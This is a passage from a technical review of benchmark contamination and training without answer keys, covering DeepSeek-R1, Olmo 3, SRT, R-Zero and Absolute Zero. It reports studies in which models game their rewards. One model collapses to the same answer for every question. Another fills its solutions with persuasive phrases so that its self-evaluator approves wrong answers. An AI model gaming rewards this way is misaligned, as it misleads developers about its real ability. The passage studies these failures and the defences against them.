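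This dose is less realistic than described, because the rate comes from a benchmark of stock exercises and the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. All 125 puzzles had duplicates at once, so MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the training examples. The duplicated half gained 13 to 17 points, only somewhat more than the other half, which suggests that much of the improvement came from learning how to handle puzzles of this type, close to what Nwadike and colleagues call task contamination. Fine-tuning on the closest non-duplicates in Olmo's data did not help, but those texts weren't MuSR-like puzzles, so the result can't show whether the gains came from duplicates of specific test items or from practice with the puzzle type. Training on newly invented MuSR puzzles that match no test item would separate the two explanations.

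Either way, a developer relying on the score from the untouched half of MuSR would have misjudged the model by ten points or more. Holding back some of a benchmark's questions gives little protection when the training data contains the rest of them or similar material.

### Cutting off the reasoning

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that a model's written reasoning hides signs of a leak, because a capable model can work out the answer whether or not it has seen the question. Their test makes the model answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. They start an open model's reply with the words that introduce a final answer, and they instruct a commercial model to give only the answer.

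Some models can do a fair amount of arithmetic without writing anything down, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence that they memorized the question. Lan and colleagues therefore write a matching question with the same structure but a new story and new numbers. In one GSM8K problem, 6 books make a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages. In the matching version, 5 notebooks make a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. Having memorized 160 as the answer to the first question does not help a model answer the second.

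They first tried the test on questions from the MATH and GSM8K training sets that DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-Math are known to have trained on. As a control, they used GSM1K, which contains school-level problems published after both models were trained. The table gives accuracy without reasoning, in percent.

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
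| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (clean) | 16.0 | – | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (clean) | 23.3 | – | 22.2 |

The gap shrinks when the question is reworded, but most of it remains. It disappears when reasoning is allowed, with Qwen2.5-Math scoring 95.8% on the original GSM8K questions and 96.2% on the new ones.

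The test also worked after reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each question in half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and then applied GRPO. Without reasoning, the model correctly answered 26.7% of a sample of 1,000 leaked questions in their original wording and 16.7% of the matching questions. Accuracy on the other half of Omni-MATH stayed about the same after training, unlike in the MuSR experiment, probably because olympiad problems have less in common with one another than MuSR's puzzles do.

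Lan and colleagues turn the gap into a score between 0.5 and 1, which they call contamination confidence. If $p$ is the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance in a clean model, then for $p$ below about 0.37 the score is

$$C = \frac{B}{B+1}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p},$$

and for larger $p$ it is 0.5. A $p$ of 0.05 gives 0.71, and a $p$ of 0.01 gives 0.89. The name invites misreading. $B$ is the most that the evidence could favour contamination, and the formula starts from even odds, so 0.89 is an upper limit on the probability of a leak. An auditor who initially put the chance at one in ten would end with 47% at most.

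All four clean cases (the two GSM1K runs and the held-out halves for two fine-tuned models) scored between 0.50 and 0.64. That is encouraging, but the paper reports no false-alarm rate, and four cases are too few to estimate one. A test with a 30% false-alarm rate would still pass all four about a quarter of the time. The most likely source of false alarms is a set of matching questions that happens to be harder. Human raters judged 93 or 94 of every 100 pairs equally difficult, but questions that are equally hard to work out in writing can differ in difficulty when solved mentally.

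Lan and colleagues' test can miss contamination when it relies only on whether a model's answers are correct. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 34.0% of the original questions and 32.4% of the new ones without reasoning, for a score of only 0.52. When the test used the probability the model gave to the correct answers, the score was above 0.998, which agrees with the word-for-word completions that Wu, Zhang and colleagues obtained from the same family of models. Auditors of commercial models usually cannot see these probabilities and have to rely on the weaker version, which uses only the answers. On that version, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.98 on MATH-500 and 0.86 on GSM8K, and the newer GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 on both. Given the Qwen result, a score of 0.55 is only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, and Lan and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about GPT-5.1's training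 data.

Small benchmarks are a problem here too. On the fine-tuned Qwen model, accuracy of 28% against 18% gave a score of 0.58 with 50 questions and 0.79 with 100, so an AIME set would be far too small. The method also works only on questions that contain numbers that can be changed.

A deeper disagreement concerns what the test should catch. A model that has practised on many problems with the same structure but different numbers may do equally well on the original and matching questions, and would then pass. Lan and colleagues consider this correct, since such a model has learned to solve the problem. The Olmo search, however, would count many of those practice problems as semantic duplicates. Which view is right depends on what a developer wants to claim. The practice undermines a claim that the score reflects reasoning in general, but not a claim that the model can solve problems like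 these.

### Recalled fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Answers in coding benchmarks are often so long and specific that a model is unlikely to reproduce them by chance. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each built from a problem reported in an open-source Python project. The model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass, and the benchmark keeps the project programmers' fix as a reference. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether models had already seen these fixes.

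OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. GPT-5 knew the reference fix and had 15 turns to draw details out of the other model, changing its approach as it went. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and staff then read the examples chosen for publication.

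All three models could reproduce fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini produced details of the description and the exact change to a rule for checking usernames, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file and function it came from. OpenAI gives no rate, so it is unclear how many of the 500 tasks are affected. When OpenAI applied the same procedure to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases and no complete fix. This suggests that GPT-5's hints alone were not enough to produce the recalled fixes.

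A model can have seen the benchmark's fixes without training on the benchmark itself. The fixes are part of public projects such as Django, a widely used web framework, so a model trained on Django's later code or release notes would have seen them. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved this task and 30 others that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

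Leaks especially help a model when a test rejects correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests of this kind. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a task even when another sensible fix would fail. Higher scores near the top of the scale may therefore partly measure memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

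### Claims that need the training data

When a model reproduces a long, specific fix from a task number, it was almost certainly exposed to that fix in training, and outsiders can show this without the developer's cooperation. The gap in the zero-reasoning test is also good evidence when it is large and based on many questions. Neither method identifies the source of the exposure, the stage of training at which it happened, or how many other questions leaked.

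A benchmark without such signs may still be contaminated. Olmo 3's developers ran decontamination and reported the model's scores on ZebraLogic. Spiesberger and colleagues, who were looking for paraphrases, later found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test questions in the data for one of the model's reinforcement learning stages. The developers have since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues could find it because the developers publish their data, so it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose data outsiders can't search.

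Developers who keep their data private could still release checkpoints from several stages of training, as Wang and colleagues recommend. An auditor would have a much better chance of detecting contamination in a checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning, since LiRA's AUROC was 89% at that point.

Even the full training data would not show how much a leak added to a score. A copied question may have had no effect, as in the short GRPO run on Qwen, or it may have raised scores on questions that were never copied, as with MuSR. Measuring the effect requires retraining the model without the leaked material and comparing the two versions. This is affordable for a model with 7 billion parameters but usually impractical for a leading commercial model.

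## DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3: filtering training data and keeping records

The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3's training data. DeepSeek keeps R1's data private but has described in some detail how it generated and filtered that data. Both developers trained on at least several hundred thousand model-written traces, and both checked for leaked test questions by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the tests.

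*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of R1, published in *Nature* eight months after DeepSeek's first report on the model. Most of the detail about data is in the article's supplement. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and links to the data, code, checkpoints and training logs.

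### Who wrote the traces

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on a base model, without showing it worked solutions. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces mixed languages and were hard to read. To train R1, Guo and colleagues collected thousands of problems, sampled several R1-Zero traces for each at a temperature of 1.0, and kept the readable ones that ended in a correct answer. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the traces in a more natural style, and people checked the results.

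After fine-tuning on these traces and running a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled from the new checkpoint to build a much larger set of about 600,000 reasoning examples, again keeping only correct responses. Where a simple rule could not compare answers, DeepSeek-V3 judged them against the reference answer. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned the original base model on all of the roughly 800,000 examples. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one more round of reinforcement learning after that.

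This is the same answer filter as STaR's, applied at a much larger scale, and it can also let through lucky guesses and flawed reasoning steps. The description of this step omits the share of attempts that passed, which is needed to apply the earlier formula for blind guesses.

Olmo 3's fine-tuning traces came from other developers' models. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on about 2.25 million examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, generated most of the mathematics and code traces, and DeepSeek-R1 generated those for chat and safety. Olmo 3 trained on its own attempts only later, during reinforcement learning.

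Publishing the traces does not reveal the training data of the models that wrote them. If QwQ-32B had memorized a test answer, for example, its trace would pass a correct-answer filter even if the reasoning in it were worthless. DeepSeek has a related problem, because some web pages in its base model's training data contain many answers written by OpenAI models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

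Guo and colleagues also repeated their reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released a month before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. This is good evidence that the method can work without traces from an earlier reasoning model, but it doesn't show how much R1's base model had learned from such traces.

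### N-gram matching on an invented question

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so a text of $w$ words contains $w-n+1$ of them. If $G_n$ denotes the set of n-grams in a text, the overlap between a test question and a training text is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|G_n(\text{test}) \cap G_n(\text{training})|}{|G_n(\text{test})|}.$$

DeepSeek removed any text that shared a single 10-gram with a test question or its reference solution. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, the Olmo team used 8-grams and removed a text when the overlap was at least 50%.

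Suppose the test contains this question: "A baker packs 12 rolls in each bag and has 180 rolls. How many bags can she fill? Show your working and give your final answer as a whole number." The question has 30 words, so it contains twenty-one 10-grams and twenty-three 8-grams. The table applies the two basic rules to five training texts, ignoring punctuation.

| Training text | Shared 10-grams | DeepSeek's rule | Shared 8-grams | Olmo's rule |
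|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 21 | Removes | 23 | Removes |
| "There are 180 buns and a bag holds 12. How many full bags is that?" | 0 | Keeps | 0 | Keeps |
| The original with "sack" for "bag", "could" for "can", and "the final answer" for "your final answer" | 0 | Keeps | 0 | Keeps |
| "Find the area of a 7 by 9 rectangle. Show your working and give your final answer as a whole number." | 3 | Removes | 5 | Keeps |
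| The original with 15 rolls per bag and 240 rolls | 10 | Removes | 12 | Removes |

Both rules miss the paraphrase, even though it poses the same problem. They also miss the third text, because changing three of its 30 words leaves no shared run of more than seven words. DeepSeek's rule wrongly removes the rectangle problem because it ends with a stock instruction. Whether removing the last text is a mistake depends on whether practice with different numbers counts as contamination.

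Olmo's 50% threshold prevents false matches from stock phrases only when the question is long. If the test question were "Compute 180/12" followed by the same instruction, the rectangle problem would contain five of the question's seven 8-grams. Ettinger and colleagues therefore added rules to ignore generic phrases, which they identified by hand for each test, and n-grams mostly made of single characters such as mathematical symbols.

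Missed paraphrases are a more serious weakness than false alarms, which matter little when training data is plentiful. DeepSeek's search removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. Even at 1,000 tokens each, those texts would make up only 0.04% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the base model's training data.

### What the searches found

DeepSeek also limited its data by date. The base model's data ends in July 2024, and the mathematics problems for later training came only from competitions before 2023. Guo and colleagues claim that these measures ensure that R1's results reflect real problem-solving, but they concede that n-gram matching cannot catch paraphrases and that tests released before 2024 may be contaminated. Their caveats are more convincing than their claim, because standard decontamination caught few of the reworded duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Without access to DeepSeek's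 data, outsiders cannot tell how many of the six million removed texts were copies of test questions.

The Olmo team used a second search tool, decon, on roughly the last 100 billion tokens of the base model's training. They focused on this stage because earlier research suggests that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. The tool samples n-grams at regular intervals. When one matches a test, the tool expands the match in both directions, counts the neighboring matches, and removes the document if the count is high enough.

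The first version failed on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD because of a processing error and DROP because its format pairs a short question with a long passage. The team fixed this by matching questions, answers and passages separately. Much of the leaked material came from existing public collections, including Flan, and some of these contained complete test or validation sets.

Widely used fine-tuning datasets have similar leaks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several found by 8-gram searches, including questions from the HumanEval coding test in the Evol-CodeAlpaca dataset and from safety tests in the WildChat dataset. Olmo 3's later training used both datasets, so it needed a filter of this kind.

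Ettinger and colleagues then measured the effect of the leaks by training matched models on 100 billion tokens, one with the leaked material and one without. Removing the material substantially lowered the scores on DROP, SQuAD and a set of mathematics problems. But it raised the score on GSM8K, even though that whole benchmark had leaked. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test.

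The comparison cannot separate the effects of memorization and practice, because the team also removed the benchmarks' training examples, including more than 60,000 from DROP. But it shows that a developer can measure a leak's effect without retraining a model from scratch. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, this stage took about a day and a half on 512 processors. At the team's rate of $2 per processor-hour, it cost about $37,000, a little over 1% of the estimated $2.75 million for the full training run.

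The ZebraLogic copies that Spiesberger and colleagues later found are harder to explain, since exact copies are the easiest matches to find with an 8-gram search. The search may have skipped a file or a benchmark, or a rule for reducing false positives may have caused the matches to be ignored. A log of which files the team compared with which tests, and how many matches it removed from each, would help show which explanation is correct.

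### Tests newer than the training data

To test R1 on questions that could not have leaked, Guo and colleagues used AIME 2025, which took place the month after R1's release. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the 2025 figures converted from scores out of 15.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 22.0 |
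| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.3 |

R1's high score in 2025 is strong evidence that memorized questions do not explain most of its ability. The scores in the table don't rule out a smaller effect from leaked questions. The 2024 exam took place before the base model's training data cutoff, and the two models built on that base both scored lower in 2025, while the OpenAI models did not. But with so few questions, the standard error of DeepSeek-V3's 17-point fall could be as large as 14 points, so chance could easily explain the pattern.

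The 2024 score may also be inflated because DeepSeek used AIME as its main validation set while developing its method, and could have kept the choices that happened to score well on it. The 2025 exam came too late to influence those choices.

R1 also scored 143.7 out of 150 on the 2024 AMC 12, an easier American competition held after the base model's data ended. Its 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, is weaker evidence. DeepSeek's pre-2023 limit applied to mathematics, and the company gives no dates for the 7,655 programming problems it collected from Codeforces and AtCoder, two of the three sites that supply LiveCodeBench.

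AIME 2025 was new to R1, but the Olmo team gathered some of its web pages between September 2024 and June 2025, a period that includes the exam. Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version with more reinforcement learning, scored 78.1% on it, slightly above R1. The validity of Olmo's score, unlike R1's, depends on the search having caught any leaked questions.

Training with random rewards is another way to look for leaks, but the Qwen experiments showed that the results are ambiguous. Ettinger and colleagues cite those experiments as a reason for releasing Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They removed problems that matched the base model's training data and published the data, problems and code, so other researchers can test random rewards on a model whose training data they can search. The older OLMo 2 models gained little from spurious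 rewards, but Olmo 3 may behave differently because its base model had already trained on reasoning traces, which could have given it habits that such rewards strengthen.

### What a usable record contains

A record should let someone trace a suspicious result back to the data and decisions behind it. For the baker question, one entry might state that an employee wrote the problem, that the second checkpoint of round three produced the trace at a temperature of 1.0, and that the other 15 attempts failed. The entry would also give the version of the answer checker and the reward of 1, and state that the filter kept the trace. If that version of the checker turned out to have a bug, the developer could find every trace that might have passed because of it.

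The last two columns of the table below summarize what the developers published. The fields and questions are inferred from the failures in the cases so far.

| Field | Question it answers | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and license of each problem | Could it have come from a test, and may others reuse it? | Types of source, with some sites named | Named datasets with counts, and the problems themselves; the team excluded unclear licenses |
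| Checkpoint that wrote each trace | Whose errors or memorized answers might it contain? | Training stage | Name of the model, for most categories |
| Sampling settings and number of attempts | How likely is it that a lucky guess passed? | Temperature for the first set of traces | Length limits, and up to 16 attempts for code |
| Verifier version | Which traces need checking again after a bug? | Method, and the judge model's prompt | Method, and the model that wrote the code tests |
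| Reward | What did training reinforce? | The rule for mathematics and science answers | Training code and logs |
| Filter decision | Why did this item stay or go? | Criteria and one total | Criteria, the search tool with its settings, and the data that remained |
| Every evaluation run, including discarded ones | How many results did the developer choose from? | Final scores, settings and some intermediate results | The same, with checkpoints that others can test again |

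DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, but it mostly describes their training data by group rather than by individual item. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. The report quotes DeepSeek's statement that the base model used only web pages and e-books, along with a more general statement that the company obtains licensed datasets from other firms. These statements may refer to different models. A source for each item would show whether the base model's training data included licensed datasets.

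DeepSeek's rewriting of traces is another reason to keep item-level records. If a final trace contains a false step, an outsider cannot tell whether R1-Zero made the error or DeepSeek-V3 introduced it while improving the style. Keeping both versions would show which model made the error. Keeping the failed attempts as well would show whether the model usually solved the problem or succeeded only once.

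Olmo 3's records are far better, but evaluation runs are the hardest part of the record to complete, even for an open project. Ettinger and colleagues trained with several learning rates, used their evaluation suite to pick the best candidate checkpoints, and made the final choice partly by trying out the models informally. To correct for this selection, a reader needs to know how many candidates they tested and what each one scored.

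The Olmo 3 team published how much each test's score varies across repeated runs of the same model. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, 0.54 on AIME 2024 and 0.25 on MATH. Picking the best of ten equally good models would therefore raise the reported score by about 2.3 points on GPQA, 0.8 on AIME and 0.4 on MATH, before counting any luck in which questions the test contains. The paper gives two GPQA scores for Olmo 3.1 Think, 57.5% in its overview and 56.7% in its detailed results. The gap is well within the normal variation and probably comes from separate runs, but only a list of runs could confirm that.

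Each score also needs a note of the training data behind it, because a score alone doesn't show whether that data was decontaminated. While choosing the data for the end of base training, the Olmo team compared five candidate mixtures, and the average score rose from 50.7 for the third to 53.1 for the fifth. The team had introduced decontamination between the two, so leaked questions no longer raised the fifth mixture's score, and the true improvement was probably larger.

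## Training without an answer key: majority votes and self-written questions

DeepSeek and the Allen Institute had reference answers for most of the mathematics problems in their reinforcement learning. When there is no answer key, a developer can use the model's most common answer as a pseudo-label, as in the flour example, where the loop rewarded four attempts that had all rounded up. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how long such a loop keeps improving a model. Other researchers have let the model write the questions as well as the answers.

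### Rewarding agreement

Shafayat and colleagues call their method Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The most common final answer to a problem becomes its label, and every solution that gives this answer receives a reward of 1. The researchers then update the model and take a new vote at the next step, so the labels change as the model does.

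They ran SRT separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, on 919 older AIME problems, and on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 mostly competition-style problems. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and an AMC test. On the MATH and AIME training sets, SRT roughly matched the best accuracy of training with an answer key. On DAPO, it performed about as well as training with an answer key at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then got much worse, while the run with an answer key continued to improve slowly.

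At its peak on DAPO, SRT reached 75% of the answer-key run's final accuracy. Before this training, the model already had about half of SRT's peak accuracy, so SRT produced about 60% of the gain from training with the answer key. The doubling in accuracy is weak evidence that the model learned much from majority votes, because random rewards also raised its AIME 2024 score by 10 points. The comparison with the answer-key run is more informative because both runs started from the same model.

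Training on majority votes can make a model more accurate without teaching it to solve anything new. Suppose that on six questions out of ten, 60% of a model's attempts are correct. On the other four, 20% are correct and 50% give the same wrong answer. A single attempt is correct 44% of the time on average. If training makes every attempt agree with the majority, accuracy rises to 60%, but a majority vote would have solved the same six questions before training. Any further gain has to come from practice on some questions improving the model's answers to others.

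### Why one fixed answer earns the maximum

Write $p_\theta(a \mid x)$ for the chance that an attempt at question $x$ ends in answer $a$. With many attempts, the average reward is close to the share of the most common answer:

$$\bar r(x) \approx \max_a\, p_\theta(a \mid x).$$

This expression does not include the correct answer. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all attempts at a question agree, whether or not they are right, so a model that answers 7 to every question receives 1. In the ten-question example, the average reward starts at 0.56 and rises to 1 as the model settles on its majority answers.

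New questions favor giving the same answer every time. A model that has learned to answer the first ten questions consistently may still score only about 0.56 on ten similar new ones, while a model that always answers 7 immediately scores 1 on them, regardless of their content. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that collapse happens sooner on hard problems because agreeing on a stock answer is then much easier than learning to solve the task. Their MATH run also collapsed, but only after more than two passes through the data, or about 1,500 steps.

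A small, fixed set of questions removes much of this pressure. When the researchers ran SRT on just the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer to nearly every question and then stopped changing, because a group of identical answers gives no training signal. Accuracy leveled off without collapsing. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a broader study of rewards that a model computes for itself, also found that training succeeded early and then collapsed, and that small datasets prevented the collapse.

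### Warning signs and repairs

In the DAPO run, the training reward jumped suddenly. At the same point, accuracy on the held-out tests fell and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The researchers then read the model's output and found almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question.

The training objective included a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. Even a divergence of 100 would lower the reward by just 0.1, while a fixed answer raises it by 0.44 in the ten-question example.

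Reward and KL divergence are easy to monitor because neither requires labels. In this run, both jumped as the collapse happened, so a developer watching them would have known to go back to an earlier checkpoint but would have had no advance warning. A gradual rise in reward is ambiguous because successful training also produces one. Developers could also count how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions, which would reveal this kind of collapse without labels.

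Shafayat and colleagues found that a small labeled validation set was enough to choose when to stop training. They held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so the chosen checkpoint was close to the best one for every test.

They also tried taking the majority votes from the original model once and storing them as permanent labels. This made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. With stored labels, a model that always answers 7 earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 7, so the fixed answer no longer pays. The drawback is that a wrong label stays wrong, even if the model later learns to solve the problem. (The majority reward in the Qwen experiments also used stored votes.)

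Finally, the researchers trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. Choosing these problems by the size of the original model's majority worked about as well as choosing them by its true success rate, which requires an answer key. After three passes through either subset, the model had not collapsed, and its accuracy was close to that of answer-key training on all of DAPO. Three passes take about 1,090 steps, roughly twice as many as the full-set run took to reach its peak.

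### A model that grades itself

A model can also supply its own reward by judging each solution separately. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. After each solution, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with an answer key. Most of that rise probably came from better formatting, because *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.8% on GSM8K for the same model before training. Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had leveled off, and eventually accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to fill its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which led the evaluator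 to approve wrong answers.

Accuracy still collapsed when the researchers averaged the verdicts of the model itself and three frozen models from other developers, because the model found phrases that worked on most of these evaluators.

Showing the evaluator the true answers to a small share of the questions did help. Accuracy stayed stable when it saw answers to 10% of the questions and declined only slightly when it saw 1%. One percent of the full GSM8K training set is about 75 problems. Labeled examples used this way are often called anchors. They change the reward, whereas developers use SRT's validation set only to decide when to stop training.

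The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few anchors were enough. Suppose empty persuasion raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 on an ordinary prompt, which adds 0.095 to the reward. On an anchored prompt, the evaluator can detect a wrong answer and might give "Yes" a probability of 0.001, compared with 0.99 for a right answer. The rewards then differ by 6.9, about 72 times the gain from persuasion. If 1% of prompts are anchored, the anchors contribute an average of 0.069 per prompt, close to the 0.094 from persuasion on the rest. At 10%, they contribute about eight times as much as persuasion. These probabilities are invented, and a reward limited to 0 or 1 would give each anchor much less influence. The experiment also covered only one small model on easy arithmetic problems, so a developer should not assume that 1% will be enough elsewhere.

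### R-Zero writes its own questions

Huang and colleagues removed the human-written questions too. Their system, R-Zero, starts with two copies of one model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. R-Zero trains the two in turn with GRPO, keeping one frozen while it trains the other.

To score a question, the Solver answers it ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the Challenger's reward is

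$$1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big|,$$

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when exactly half of the attempts agree. The penalty equals the share of the batch made up of similarly worded questions, so if 30% of a batch is near-copies of one question, each copy loses 0.3.

The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero keeps only those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these questions, with the majority answer as the label.

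This design is flawed because $\hat p$ measures agreement, not accuracy. "How many whole numbers lie between 1 and 10?" has the answer 8 or 10, depending on whether the ends count. If the Solver's attempts split evenly, this ambiguous question earns the top reward, passes the gate, and enters training with a label decided by a single vote. If the Solver instead makes the same mistake on a question nine times in ten, the question looks too easy and R-Zero discards it.

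The pseudo-labels became less accurate as training went on. VentureBeat reports that 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third, judged against a strong language model. Part of the decline occurred because the Challenger was writing harder questions, as intended, and the Solver was more likely to get them wrong.

The next table gives the average score on mathematics tests by round. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model come from the *R-Zero* project page.

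| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | – |

Huang and colleagues describe the later declines as a collapse that larger models only delay. But the declines are only two or three points, and every model was still well above its starting score after four rounds. That is very different from SRT's run on DAPO. The 4-billion-parameter model also kept improving through the third round while its labels were getting worse, so whether training helps can't depend only on label accuracy. Wrong labels may do limited harm to these models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning, and in the Qwen experiments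 even deliberately wrong labels raised scores.

It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from training the Challenger. In the paper's main results, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 48.6 to 52.1 on questions from an untrained Challenger and to 53.7 with the full method, so about two-thirds of the gain required no Challenger training. The share was only a third for the 4-billion-parameter model. Some of the claimed improvement outside mathematics disappeared when Huang and colleagues revised the paper. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the smaller model's starting score was 37.4 on the 2025 project page and 50.6 in the 2026 version, which cut the reported gain from 14 points to 5.

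R-Zero's gate appears to matter most outside mathematics. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 47.4, while its average on general tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, close to the untrained model's 26.3. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average more, to 45.8.

### Variations on the loop

Other teams have tried to improve the questions or their labels. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the Solver disagree. That could steer the Challenger towards questions that are hard in an interesting way, but ambiguous questions also produce disagreement, so the reward could favour them too.

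*False Frontiers* (2026) studied search agents in a setup where one model writes questions and answers from documents and another model trains on them. The second model's performance on new questions determines the first model's reward. If the second model has learned a wrong answer from a document, it may give the same wrong answer as the first model when a later question draws on that document. The question then earns credit as solvable but challenging, even though both models are wrong. Training reward and this false agreement rose together.

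More careful labeling, which required six extra generations per question, only partly reduced the problem. The proposed remedy splits the documents into two groups and trains a solver on each. The solver trained on one group then scores questions from the other, so it cannot repeat an error it learned from the same document. The two solvers could still share errors from their original training.

A decline after a few rounds is not inevitable. *MM-Zero* (2026) applied a self-written curriculum to models that process images as well as text. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five. Nobody knows whether it would have declined later, and a fixed limit of three or four rounds would have stopped this run too early. (One proposed alternative for R-Zero stops the loop when new questions stop adding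 information.)

### Absolute Zero and answers from a computer

When a model writes its own questions, the answers can come from outside the model. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write and solve programming puzzles, and they ran the programs in Python to get the true answers. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. The solver sees part of this and must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output pairs. In program-writing puzzles, the solver sees only half of the pairs and its program must also pass the other half, so it can't succeed by listing the answers it was shown.

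Absolute Zero gives the proposer (the model in its question-writing role) no reward if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate. The table compares this with R-Zero's reward before the repetition penalty, for ten attempts at one question.

| Attempts that match the label | R-Zero, label from majority vote | Absolute Zero, label from Python |
|---|---|---|
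| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | Impossible | 0 |

Absolute Zero can favor puzzles that the solver gets right only once in ten attempts, because running Python verifies the one correct answer. In R-Zero, ten different answers usually mean that there is no reliable label.

A puzzle enters the training pool only if its program runs without errors, returns something, avoids certain packages that could damage the computer, and returns the same output when run twice. The last check removes programs whose output depends on chance, but it can miss some. A program that returns heads or tails at random passes half the time, and one that gives an unusual output once in 20 runs passes about 90% of the time ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$).

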